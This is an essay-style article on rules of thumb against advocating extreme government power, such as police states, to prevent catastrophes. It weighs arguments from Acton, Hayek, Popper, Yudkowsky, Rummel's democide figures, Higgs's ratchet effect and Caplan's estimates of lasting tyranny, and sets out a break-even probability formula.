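# Heuristics against advocating extreme government power, and how much evidence should overturn them

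## What the rule says and what counts as extreme power

A heuristic against advocating extreme government power is a rule of thumb not to call for sweeping powers of coercion or surveillance, even when they seem justified, unless the evidence is far stronger than an ordinary policy would need. The rule matters most in arguments about catastrophe, because preventing a catastrophe is the best reason for giving a government that much power.

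Suppose a respected virologist concludes that cheap gene-synthesis machines will soon let one person create a plague. She estimates a one in ten chance of an attack in the next twenty years, which would kill 500 million people. She argues that licences and inspections will fail because the machines will fit in a garage, and that only a state that can enter any home, read any message and hold suspects without trial, for as long as such machines exist, could prevent the attack. Her published work is sound, she has no financial stake in the answer, and none of her listeners can find a flaw in her argument. If a listener half believes her, should they campaign for such a state?

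Someone who holds the rule answers no, or at least not yet. Matthew Barnett takes this position in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), which argues against a long halt to AI development. He writes that he is "not dogmatically opposed" to a global police state but has "a heuristic against pushing for one", and he thinks it generally takes strong evidence to override that heuristic. Anna Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* (2025) compares ethical heuristics in general to the reusable patterns that programmers use to keep large software manageable.

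A heuristic is a rule that gives good results over many cases without a new calculation for each one. For example, many people hang up on anyone who phones and asks for their bank password. They don't weigh the caller's story first, because a competent fraudster will have as good a story as a real bank clerk. Occasionally the caller really is from the bank, and hanging up wastes ten minutes. This is a standing rule because they adopted it beforehand and follow it even when a particular caller sounds genuine.

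A prior is the confidence someone has in a claim before looking at the evidence at hand. For example, most people who hear a smoke alarm at breakfast assume it's burnt toast, because it usually has been before, and they would need to see something like flames in the hallway to change their minds. People who hold the rule have a similarly strong prior that extreme power will turn out worse than its advocates expect.

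The expected catastrophe is the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. For example, a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing a £300,000 house is an expected loss of £300 a year. For the virologist's plague, the expected loss is 50 million deaths. If her probability were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, it would still be 500,000. So if a disaster is large enough, almost any countermeasure can seem worthwhile, even to people who think the disaster very unlikely. The expected harm of the countermeasure is calculated in the same way, and how strong the evidence must be depends on how the two results compare.

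### Three strengths of the rule

The rule comes in different strengths, and the virologist's listener would act differently under each.

If he treats the rule as a tie-breaker, he weighs the arguments first and uses the rule only when the cases for and against the police state are about equally strong. If the case for is slightly stronger, he campaigns for the police state, so the rule adds hardly anything to ordinary weighing.

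Someone who treats the rule against advocating extreme government power as an absolute ban refuses to advocate a police state even when a plague is certain and the police state is sure to stop it. Philosophers call such a ban a deontological bar. Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* explains the appeal of these bars with the example of assassinating a bad elected leader. The would-be assassin may be wrong about what will follow. Even if he is right, far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, so the only stable arrangement is for everyone to refuse, including the brilliant forecasters.

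Alexander runs into difficulty once he allows exceptions to a ban. He imagines losing 10% of his subscribers to bloggers who spread misinformation and decides that the loss is too small to justify spreading it himself. He then asks how large a loss would be enough, and has no answer. An absolute ban avoids this question, but it would mean letting the 500 million die.

The version under debate lies between these two. It is a strong presumption that evidence can defeat, much as jurors in a criminal trial must acquit a defendant they think probably did it, but convict if the proof is sufficient. The listener tells the virologist that her forecast isn't enough, however sound it looks. He should also be able to tell her what would be enough, because if he can't describe any evidence that would defeat his presumption, it is really an absolute ban. It might be enough if the police foiled an attempt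 with one of these machines, or if several independent teams reached her result and watched every milder measure fail. Barnett names a condition of this kind when he agrees that a global police state would be the lesser evil where an AI catastrophe is "clearly imminent".

### A rule for action, not a belief about danger

The rule governs what a person advocates or does, not what they believe about the threat. Whether a garage machine can build a lethal virus depends on biochemistry, so declining to campaign for a police state doesn't show that the plague is unlikely. The listener can consistently tell the virologist that she is probably right about the machines and that he still won't join her campaign.

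Some people dislike a remedy so much that they persuade themselves the problem isn't real. Others become convinced of the problem and treat the case for the remedy as proved too. But the virologist has made at least two further claims that need their own evidence: that the police state would work, and that nothing milder would.

Barnett's essay sets out a heuristic against pushing for a police state. It also reflects his belief, in 2023, that the arguments for an AI catastrophe were abstract and had little connection to how real systems behave. The heuristic doesn't depend on that belief. A reader who thinks he was quite wrong about the danger can still keep the heuristic, but will think the evidence is closer to overriding it.

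The rule also permits many other measures. Barnett was sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and to licences for powerful systems. The virologist's listener could campaign for vaccine research, for screening of the companies that sell synthetic DNA, or for a register of the machines. He could even study what a police state would achieve and publish the results, as long as he didn't call for one.

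### A four-step scale of power

Every law is backed by some coercion, so coercion alone can't make a power extreme. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) recalls reading as a child P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. He first took the libertarian lesson from it, but later came to think there was an important distinction between two kinds of violence. Under the rule, how extreme a power is depends on how far it escapes the usual limits of courts, elections, rights and time limits. Four steps are enough to sort most proposals.

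1. Ordinary regulation. The state makes general rules, courts apply them, and a later parliament can repeal them. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), gives the classic test, that government is "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand". Compulsory driving licences are an example.

2. Emergency powers with courts, elections and an end date. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations in an emergency without waiting for a new statute. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make fresh ones. Ministers may not use them to amend the Human Rights Act.

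3. Open-ended domestic powers without effective checks. Hitler's Germany is the example. The Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933 suspended freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and the privacy of the post "until further notice", and no further notice came while the regime lasted.

4. Global power with no outside rival. History offers no instance, so the example has to be hypothetical: a single world government with a secret police.

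Global power is a separate step because a world tyranny might not end the way past tyrannies have. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises the economist Bryan Caplan's argument. Totalitarian states, which try to control nearly all of public and private life, have fallen to foreign armies or softened when a dictator died and the successors relaxed the system. Caplan thinks the successors did so partly because they could see how differently people lived under other governments. A world tyranny would face no foreign armies, and its leaders would have no other governments to compare theirs with. This could lead to lock-in, a state of affairs that is nearly impossible to reverse.

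The rule applies in full to unchecked domestic power and to global power. Emergency powers are a borderline case because they suspend some limits and keep others, so a weaker presumption against them seems right. Ordinary regulation needs only the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

A power's step depends on how it works in practice, even if its text says otherwise. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was set to expire after four years. A Reichstag with no opposition renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. An end date limits a power only if somebody is free to let the power expire. Lasting a long time doesn't make a power extreme, though. Barnett points to Germany's 2011 halt to nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident, which was meant to last three months but became a phase-out of every reactor in the country. That is a fair warning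 about temporary measures, but the phase-out stayed on the lowest step because it bound only one industry, under laws that German voters could have told their representatives to reverse.

Often the dispute is about which step a proposal would end on. Barnett argues that an AI pause kept up for more than a few decades would plausibly need a police state, because somebody somewhere would always gain by breaking it. He does not accuse the pause's supporters of wanting one. A critic in the comments under *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), an essay from the same debate, called this sort of choice a "scary false alternative". The critic wrote that people had raised the same alarm about plans to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the weapons stayed mostly contained without a global dictatorship. Both points are fair, but they are in tension. Advocates tend to judge a measure by the step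 where it starts, while opponents tend to judge it by the worst step they can imagine it reaching. The virologist, for instance, asks for unchecked power only at home. But her plague would cross borders and could come from a garage in any country, so if her reasoning is right, it probably extends beyond one country.

### Ancestry in Acton, Hayek and Popper

The idea of a presumption against great power that strengthens as the power grows goes back at least to Lord Acton. The historian Mandell Creighton had argued for judging popes and kings leniently. Acton replied in April 1887, in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, that any presumption should run against the holders of power, "increasing as the power increases", shortly before his famous sentence about absolute power corrupting absolutely. He was writing about dead rulers, whom he thought historians had to judge because the courts mostly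 had not. The modern rule applies the same principle to offices that nobody has filled yet.

Acton distrusted the men in office, but Hayek's argument against central economic planning gives a reason to distrust the office even when decent people design it. Hayek argued that a society that plans everything has to produce agreement on everything before it can act at all, while a free society can act together on the few matters its members agree about. People with high ideals may then bring about "the very opposite" of what they were striving for, in the words of the summary at the head of the condensed edition of *The Road to Serfdom*.

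In *Utopia and Violence*, an essay from just after the Second World War, Karl Popper argues that a politician who first fixes an ideal society and then works towards it is driven to repression. In his view, science can't settle which ideal is right, so the politician has to win over or crush rival visions. Reaching the ideal also takes a long time, and people's aims change along the way, which would waste the sacrifices already made. The politician therefore has to suppress criticism to hold the aim steady. In one of his books, quoted in the 1951 review *The Politics of Democracy*, Popper concludes that a blueprint for the whole of society demands "a strong centralized rule of a few".

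Popper's work supports the rule less clearly than it seems to. He advised removing concrete evils instead of building ideal societies, and a plague is a concrete evil. He also saw no reason why an international police force could not suppress aggression between nations, so he might not have rejected the virologist's proposal. On the other hand, he had in mind evils that people already suffer and can describe, such as poverty and disease, which is why he thought reasonable people could agree about them, and her plague is only a forecast. The mechanism he described also fits her remedy well, because the people running a surveillance state that must last as long as the machines do would have strong reason to silence anyone who came to doubt that it was worth having.

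In these passages, none of the three sets a standard of evidence that could overturn the presumption. The modern version of the rule adds one, which can be tested against episodes in which people cited a feared catastrophe to justify extraordinary power.

### Five questions for each case

Hindsight distorts such a test. When a disaster never comes, the people who feared it look foolish, even if they had good reasons, and a power that a government later gave up looks safer than it was. The questions about what people knew at the time are therefore separate from those about what happened.

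1. What did people fear, and how confident were they?
2. What power did they seek, and on which step of the scale did it stand?
3. What could they have known at the time, about the danger and about milder remedies?
4. What happened, both to the danger and to the power?
5. What would someone following the rule have advised, given only what people knew then?

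## Reasons for holding a standing rule, and objections to it

The virologist's listener could ignore standing rules and judge her proposed police state on its merits, as he would any other proposal. People who hold the rule distrust that approach for four main reasons. They think human judgement about power is biased, governments with extreme power have killed enormous numbers of people, emergency powers outlast emergencies, and power-seekers take over campaigns for central control. All four reasons face serious objections, and a more general objection applies to the rule however good the reasons are.

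### Biased judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, gives the argument from bias in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He starts with a guess about why revolutionaries often believe themselves morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, then become corrupt in power themselves. Evolution could produce this pattern without anyone planning it. If ancestors who sincerely felt righteous while taking power, and then used it to benefit themselves, left more descendants, people today would inherit both tendencies.

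On this account, a would-be ruler will feel justified whether or not his rule would help anyone, so the feeling is almost no evidence that it would. Yudkowsky calls this problem "corrupted hardware". His remedy is a rule fixed in advance: "do not cheat to seize power even when it would provide a net benefit". He avoids the milder wording "when it seems to provide a net benefit" because everyone who wants an exception believes the benefit in their own case is real.

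Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* (2008) adds a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Some kinds of action, which he calls black-swan bets, occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person deciding never thought of. That person can't include such dangers in a calculation, so the bet will keep looking worthwhile until the disaster happens.

Someone who knows about both problems could try to allow for them and redo the calculation. For example, a listener who suspects that he overrates police states could halve his estimate of the benefits and see whether the plan still looks good. Yudkowsky considers this objection and answers that the same brain would be doing the correcting, so the correction may be corrupt too. He has also noticed that people who excuse themselves from their ethics always end up with laxer rules. If they were only removing errors, some would end up with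 stricter rules.

Even so, Yudkowsky doesn't endorse an absolute ban. He imagines telling a philosopher that no human could ever be certain that murdering one person would save five, then admits that this answer seems like a dodge, since the world can force such choices on people. He also discusses the Norwegian saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* during the Second World War to destroy heavy water bound for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman caught them on board, but he believed their story that they were fleeing the Gestapo and let them stay. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, thanked him and shook his hand but didn't warn him. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he still "can't say a word against" what Haukelid did.

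The argument applies less clearly to people who only advocate power for a state. Yudkowsky's rule is about cheating to take power for oneself, whereas the listener would be campaigning lawfully to give power to a ministry. If people evolved to overrate actions that benefit themselves, the listener has no special reason to overrate this one. Yudkowsky later called for an international treaty to halt superintelligent AI, so he evidently doesn't think the bias rules out all advocacy of state power.

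Self-serving bias is a risk for some advocates of the police state. The virologist would be an obvious choice to advise the new ministry, and the politicians who expected to run it would gain even more. But the bias can also lead people to oppose the police state. The owner of a company that makes the gene-synthesis machines would lose a fortune, so he should distrust his conviction that liberty is at stake. The argument from self-serving bias is weak when applied to an ordinary voter with little to gain or lose. It is also a conjecture, and the essay reports no experiment that tests it.

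Two parts of the argument apply better to a disinterested advocate. The officials who would run the police state are likely to be biased in its favour even if the person who campaigned for it was not, and unforeseen disasters can happen no matter who is in charge. A disinterested advocate should therefore worry less about their own motives than about what officials would do with extreme power. There is some direct historical evidence of how officials use such power.

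### The death toll of powerful governments

*20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of the political scientist R. J. Rummel's *Death by Government* (1994), estimates that governments murdered almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. By Rummel's count, about 38.5 million people died in battle in all the wars of the same period. He calls the murders "democide", meaning the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents acting on official policy. The term includes deaths from overwork in labour camps and from deliberate famines, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle.

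Rummel attributed nearly 128 million deaths, about three-quarters of the total, to Nazi Germany and the communist regimes of the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Vietnam and Yugoslavia. The Khmer Rouge killed over 31% of Cambodia's people in less than four years. Democracies accounted for about 1% of the total, mostly by killing foreign civilians in wartime, for instance by bombing cities. Rummel concluded that the more power a government has, the more people it kills.

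Few of these governments kept honest records of their victims, so Rummel worked from other people's estimates. He collected over 8,100 estimates from more than a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and groups. For each regime he worked out a lowest and a highest figure, chose what he considered a cautious figure in between, and added these up. Adding up the highest figures instead gave a possible total near 360 million.

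The totals depend heavily on what Rummel counted as murder. On his website, also under the title *20th Century Democide*, he later raised his total for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million. He added 38 million deaths from China's famine of 1958 to 1962, none of which he had counted before, because he had decided that the famine was an intentional result of policy, as Barbara Harff (2017) reports. He added another 50 million for the colonies. The colonial deaths complicate his contrast between democracies and dictatorships, because some of the colonial powers held free elections at home. But colonial governors didn't answer to the people they ruled, so these deaths still fit his claim that unchecked power kills.

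Later historians dispute many of Rummel's figures. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) lists his toll for Stalin alone as over 42 million. In the New York Review of Books article *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?* (2011), the historian Timothy Snyder drew on two decades of research in Eastern European archives and put Stalin's deliberate killings of civilians at about six million, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps. Rummel thought that almost 40 million people had died in the Soviet labour camps over some 70 years. Snyder gives two to three million for the whole Stalin period and points out that, outside the war years, the great majority of prisoners left the camps alive. But Rosefielde (1997), who also used the new evidence, argued from population data that Stalin killed at least 5.2 million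 people between 1927 and 1938 alone, and most likely around 10 million.

Rummel's method may also have pushed his figures up. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Tomislav Dulić examined the estimates for communist Yugoslavia and found that they rested largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased authors. He also criticised Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. They may not, because an estimate can't fall below zero but can be far above the true toll. For example, if the true toll were 50,000, the midpoint between estimates of zero and a million would be ten times too high. Rummel wrote a rebuttal, but Dulić replied in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) that it avoided his central complaint about the quality of the sources.

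Harff, who studies genocide, had likewise complained in the 1990s that Rummel nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. She later became more sympathetic, because she had tried to compile such data herself and concluded that nobody could do it reliably. Even without any of Rummel's totals, three governments caused over 50 million deaths. Snyder's broader figures for Hitler and Stalin come to more than 21 million, and he mentions 30 million or more who starved in Mao's Great Leap Forward.

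The bigger problem with the record is selection. People remember Stalin, Mao and Hitler because they killed so many, so these cases show how bad extreme power can get, but not how often it gets that bad. A fair estimate would need to include all the governments that ever held such power, even the ones that did little with it. Harff gives Saudi Arabia as an example of a highly authoritarian state whose executions number only in the hundreds. She also points to Sri Lanka, a democracy whose military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people around 1989. In her view, power permits mass killing but is not its root cause, and the largest death tolls came from governments trying to remake society to fit an ideology. If she is right, the record may be weaker evidence against giving power to the virologist, who only wants to stop a plague.

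Her own study, *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003), uses a better sample because it starts from crises instead of deaths. Of 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, genocide or political mass murder began in 35, or 28%. Where other risk factors were present, a crisis under an autocratic government was about three and a half times as likely to lead to mass killing as one under a democratic government. This supports a weaker version of Rummel's claim, but the sample includes only states in crisis, so the risk under a stable autocracy could be much lower.

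Someone who holds the rule can accept all this and reply that a small chance of mass killing still matters a great deal. Suppose one police state in twenty commits mass killing, and kills a tenth of its people. In a country of 60 million, the expected toll of creating one is 300,000 deaths. The virologist's good intentions don't remove that risk, because she won't choose who runs the ministry in thirty years. But the reply shows only that the expected harm is large, not that it exceeds the plague's expected toll, which she puts at 50 million deaths.

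### Powers that outlast the emergency

A government could use extreme power well in an emergency and still do great harm by keeping it afterwards. The best-known argument for expecting this comes from *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) by the economic historian Robert Higgs, which the economics website Econlib summarises. Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the First World War, the Depression and the Second World War. During each crisis it raised taxes, started new programmes and regulated more. It gave up much of the new power when the crisis ended, but never all of it. Higgs called this the ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that can turn in only one direction.

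The top rate of federal income tax shows the pattern. It was 7% in 1915, rose to 77% in 1918, and had fallen to 25% by 1925, still more than three times the prewar rate. Higgs thinks numbers like these miss part of the growth of government, because new legal powers don't show up in data on spending or staff. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he also stresses that nobody can experiment on a society and then simply drop the experiment, because people will have adapted to it. An agency created in a crisis, for example, soon has employees and clients who would lose out if it closed.

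In their introduction to a set of papers on Higgs's model, Hall and Yonk (2025) describe Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall's extension of it to "compounded" crises, in which several emergencies, real or perceived, contribute to the same growth of government. Coyne and Hall apply the extension to America's nuclear weapons.

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject this theory, which lawyers had used to argue that judges should enforce constitutional rights as strictly in an emergency as at any other time. They ask what mechanism would stop voters and legislators who were able to grant a power from withdrawing it once they no longer need it. They also question whether a leftover power is necessarily bad, and suggest that an emergency might sometimes leave people with more liberty than before.

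Some measures the American government adopted in crises have lasted, and others have been reversed. Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917 and strengthened it in 1918 with the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to abuse the government in print. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in 1920, but the Espionage Act is still in force. Federal deposit insurance dates from the Depression, and hardly anyone wants to abolish it. In 1971, partly in reaction to the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, Congress prohibited the detention of citizens without an Act of Congress, which gave them stronger formal protection against detention than they had before the war.

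Posner and Vermeule also doubt that people panic in emergencies and support foolish measures. In their 2004 reply to a critic, they suggest that people who come to favour more security at a moderate cost to liberty may simply have recalculated the costs. A family that buys a better lock after a burglary hasn't necessarily panicked. Vermeule (2008) adds that presidents and ministers usually gain power in emergencies, as they should, and that the question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

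In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule argue that democracy is no more likely to go wrong in an emergency than in normal times, and that judges are less able to correct it then. A judge who must rule within days on a secret threat will usually know less about it than the ministers do. They conclude that courts should usually defer to the government in a crisis. In *Tyrannophobia* (2009) they go further and call the American fear of dictatorship an irrational attitude that has blocked useful reforms. They argue that the United States has never had a dictator or come close, and that it's implausible that the fear prevented one.

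That last claim is hard to test in the United States alone, because Americans have feared dictators for as long as they have avoided them. The argument about mechanisms is stronger, but it works only where elections and legislatures still function. When a government can arrest the legislators who might repeal its powers, as Hitler's could under the Reichstag Fire Decree, the power to arrest them is the missing mechanism.

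Higgs's evidence is similarly limited. Most of it concerns taxes, spending and regulation in a country that remained a democracy throughout, so it gives little reason to think that a checked emergency power will grow into a tyranny. The experience of many countries during the Covid-19 pandemic is a broader test of how often emergency powers recede. But we hardly need historical evidence to expect the virologist's police state to persist, because she is asking for a power that lasts as long as the machines do.

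### Capture and backfire

Anna Salamon's *Ethical Design Patterns* is more concerned with what happens to people who campaign for extreme government power than with governments that already have it. She describes a conflict between two rules of thumb that she thinks are both worth keeping. With advanced AI in mind, she proposes Heuristic C, that if most experts give something more than a 10% chance of killing everyone, "we probably shouldn't let companies build it". Heuristic D is to avoid seeking central or governmental control of technology or research, because this could enable totalitarianism or other abuses. The two conflict because stopping a company usually takes a government.

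Heuristic D rests on a worry that a government may promise to help with a cause and then use the movement as a "fig leaf" while it gathers power for itself. Salamon cites the history of communism, which promised to help poor people and in her view didn't. Suppose that an interior ministry has wanted for years to read everyone's messages. It can use the virologist's plague as a reason to do so, and she may be so glad of its support that she doesn't ask whether it has any plan to find the machines.

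People who think survival matters most might decide to follow C and ignore D. Salamon allows that this might sometimes be the best course, but she expects it to do serious harm. It would raise the risk of totalitarianism more than necessary, because a movement that has decided to disregard this danger won't take much care to limit it. People who hate totalitarianism would oppose the movement, and some would attack its evidence as well as its proposals, which would make it harder for anyone to work out how serious the original threat was.

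She also expects the movement's own members to suffer. Part of each of them still hates totalitarianism, so they would work with less energy and think less clearly about what they were doing. Having trained themselves not to mind one loss of freedom, they might stop respecting freedom even when respecting it would require no sacrifice. Salamon bases these predictions on her experience of movements and offers no measurements to support them. Polarisation is the easiest of the predicted harms to check, since it would be visible in who opposes the movement and what they say.

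Salamon uses the story of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s, to show how badly people think when two of their values conflict. Semmelweis had abundant data showing that doctors could greatly reduce the death rate among women giving birth, which was about 7%, by washing their hands in a chlorine solution. The hospital could have tested this cheaply in a month, but it dismissed him instead. Salamon thinks his colleagues avoided looking at the evidence partly because they had no acceptable way to care about the dead women and still respect doctors who might have killed them. She admits that the lack of a germ theory was also part of the explanation.

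Her solution is a "bridging heuristic", a further rule that lets people keep two good rules when they conflict. Sometimes it gives one rule priority within a limited area. For example, Jewish law lets people break the Sabbath to save a life, and this exception hasn't led observant Jews to give up the Sabbath. Other times it makes a particular person responsible for a judgement call. Having a designated driver is a more everyday bridging heuristic, since it lets people take drunk driving seriously and still go to the pub.

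Salamon doesn't offer a finished bridge between C and D, although she would bet at decent odds that one is possible. The virologist's bridge might be a campaign for compulsory licences and inspections of the machines, with a public promise to oppose any bill that allows searches without a warrant. The promise would help her supporters notice if somebody took over their cause. It would also require accepting some extra risk of plague, and a bridge can't help much if the virologist is right that nothing short of a police state would work.

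A commenter on the essay doubts that better ethical rules would achieve much. Countries agreed to act on cigarettes, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only after enormous and visible harm. The commenter blames the delay on a lack of undeniable evidence and on the difficulty democracies have in acting when a few companies profit from harm spread thinly over everyone. Salamon conceded in reply that she shouldn't have expected a consensus, but she still thought people were reluctant to speak up for Heuristic C in a way they hadn't been about the ozone layer.

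Another commenter remarked that industries pay to create doubt, so capture is a risk on both sides. A ministry can use the fear of plague as a cover for seizing power, and a manufacturer can use the fear of tyranny as a cover for selling dangerous machines. Advocates on either side therefore have reason to examine their allies. The risk weighs more heavily against extreme power because voters can still regulate a manufacturer who fooled them, but they may have no way to remove a secret police. This difference disappears if the catastrophe would be just as permanent.

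### A rule that is almost always right

Even if all four reasons are good, a rule can usually be right and still fail when it matters. Scott Alexander makes this objection in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. He imagines a security guard at a shop that burglars almost never visit. Every noise the guard checks turns out to be the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it.

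In another of Alexander's stories, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's experts study the lava honestly and sometimes raise false alarms. Others secretly assume that the volcano will never erupt. The queen punishes the false alarms and promotes the confident experts, who are right every year until the eruption kills everyone.

Someone who opposes every proposal for extreme power would have the same kind of record. Most feared catastrophes don't happen, and most police states aren't worth having, so this person would look wise for decades without examining any of the proposals. Alexander also warns against counting such opinions more than once. If ten commentators reject the virologist's plan because they follow the same rule, a listener who already follows it learns nothing about gene synthesis from them.

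Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that the guard is more useful than a rock because he would get up if he heard someone smashing up the place. The inscription would also help a guard who used to suspect a burglar whenever the wind blew, as long as he read it as "almost certainly no robbers". Mowshowitz also defends a doctor in Alexander's essay who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Over a 40-year career she sees about 160,000 patients and misses perhaps three fatal cancers, one of them incurable. That is one preventable death for every 80,000 patients, and she spares the others many needless tests and treatments.

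This defence works for the doctor because each of her mistakes kills one person. One missed plague would kill 500 million, so a rule that is wrong once in a thousand cases could do more harm in that one case than it prevented in all the others. But granting extreme power on a false alarm is also much worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. Because both mistakes could be so harmful, it is hard to say how often the rule can be wrong and still be worth following.

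Alexander's objection applies most strongly to people who stop investigating because they expect to say no. The guard can follow a strict rule against shooting at noises and still check the window each time he hears one. Similarly, the virologist's listener can refuse to campaign for her police state and still care whether anyone tests the machines. If he doesn't, he is no more useful than the rock, which gives the same answer whatever the evidence.

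## How much evidence should outweigh the rule

The virologist's listener differs from the rock only if some amount of evidence would change his answer. To say how much, he needs to know the break-even probability of disaster, at which an extreme measure's expected benefits equal its expected harms. He also has to decide how far to trust the arguments behind the numbers, because a persuasive person can argue for numbers that support either answer.

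### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe without the measure, C the loss the catastrophe would cause, and r the share of the danger the measure removes, which is less than 1 for most measures. If the police state is certain to stop every plague-maker in time, r is 1, and if it never stops any, r is 0. The expected benefit of the measure is p × r × C.

The measure also does harm. Some of the harm is certain, such as the imprisonment of innocent people, and k stands for this cost. The rest is a risk. Let q be the chance of a lasting tyranny that the measure adds to whatever chance there was already, and T the loss from such a tyranny. The measure pays only if:

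p × r × C > q × T + k

Dividing both sides by r × C gives the break-even probability:

break-even p = (q × T + k) ÷ (r × C)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a police state would halve the danger (r = 0.5) but add a 5% chance of lasting tyranny (q = 0.05). Suppose also that the tyranny would be four-fifths as bad as the catastrophe (T = 0.8C) and the certain harm a hundredth as bad (k = 0.01C). The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.8C + 0.01C, or 0.05C. The expected benefit is 0.5 × p × C, which equals the expected harm when p is 10%. The virologist puts the chance of an attack at 10%, so on these numbers her proposal's expected benefit would exactly equal its expected harm.

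Now suppose the police state would remove only a tenth of the danger, perhaps because the machines are easy to hide. If everything else stays the same, the break-even probability rises to 50%. If the police state would remove less than a twentieth of the danger, it wouldn't be worth having even if the plague were certain.

The table gives the break-even probability for other values of r and q, with T and k as before.

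| Added chance of lasting tyranny | Measure removes 50% of the danger | Removes 20% | Removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6% | 9% | 18% |
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 45% | 90% |
| 25% | 42% | never worth it | never worth it |

Because the formula multiplies p by r, overestimating the measure's effectiveness fivefold produces as large an error as overestimating the danger fivefold. Yet debates about catastrophes are usually about p. The virologist is an authority on whether a garage machine can make a lethal virus, but her proposal depends just as much on how well police search garages, which she has no special knowledge of.

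A commenter on the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* raises the same doubt about using mass surveillance against a deadly pandemic. The surveillance would be good only if a government actually used it to stop the pandemic and did no greater harm with it afterwards. The commenter thinks neither is very likely under any familiar form of government, and adds that really good vaccines or protective equipment would also work.

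Milder measures weaken the case for a police state because they leave less danger for it to remove. If vaccines and licences would cut the chance of an attack from 10% to 4%, the listener should use 4% for p. The police state whose expected benefits equalled its expected harms at 10% would then have benefits well below its harms. An advocate who compares extreme power with doing nothing therefore overstates the case for it, unless nothing milder would work at all.

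The size of the police state matters too. Suppose the virologist wants one only in her own country of 60 million people, which has about 1% of the world's garages. Even if the police there stop every attacker, r is only 0.01, and the expected benefit is 500,000 lives. Subtracting the previous section's rough estimate of 300,000 expected deaths from mass killing in such a country leaves 200,000 lives, or one for every 300 residents, to weigh against the certain harm of living under the police state. So the listener should reject her plan if that harm would be worse for the average resident than a 1 in 300 risk of death. Many people would accept a larger risk to avoid living in a police state.

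A world police state could search every garage, so r would be much higher. But it would put everybody at risk of tyranny, and there would be no outside country to rescue them. An advocate who assumes the effectiveness of a world police state but only the dangers of a national one is mixing up two proposals.

The balance may change over time. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) observes that the communist countries had very low crime rates because everyone feared the state. Their poverty and oppression vastly outweighed that advantage, but only because individual criminals couldn't do much damage. Until now, anyone who wanted to kill more than a few thousand people needed a government, and Huemer expects technology to change that. If he is right, p and C will rise while the dangers of tyranny stay the same. But r may fall, because a technology that lets one person kill millions from a garage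 may also make that person very hard to catch.

### Caplan's estimates of lasting tyranny

Of these quantities, q is probably the hardest to estimate, because there has never been a lasting world tyranny. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more.

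His probability drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the thousand years, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. For a world in which genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he estimates 3% if parents stay free to use the screening as they like and 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

Caplan begins by arguing that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to it. He rejects the common explanation that it collapsed because it didn't work, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan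 thinks a politburo that considered only hard-liners for the top job could have kept the Soviet Union going.

Other countries made this harder because officials could compare their own country with them. As the first section explained, officials in a world tyranny would have no such comparison. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to overthrow it at little risk to themselves. A world government could stagnate safely because it would have no neighbours. This is why Caplan's estimate is 250 times as high for a world with one country as for a world with no fewer countries than now. Technology could also help a regime to last. A ruling party might use genetic tests to keep out potential doubters, and life extension might keep a dictator in office indefinitely.

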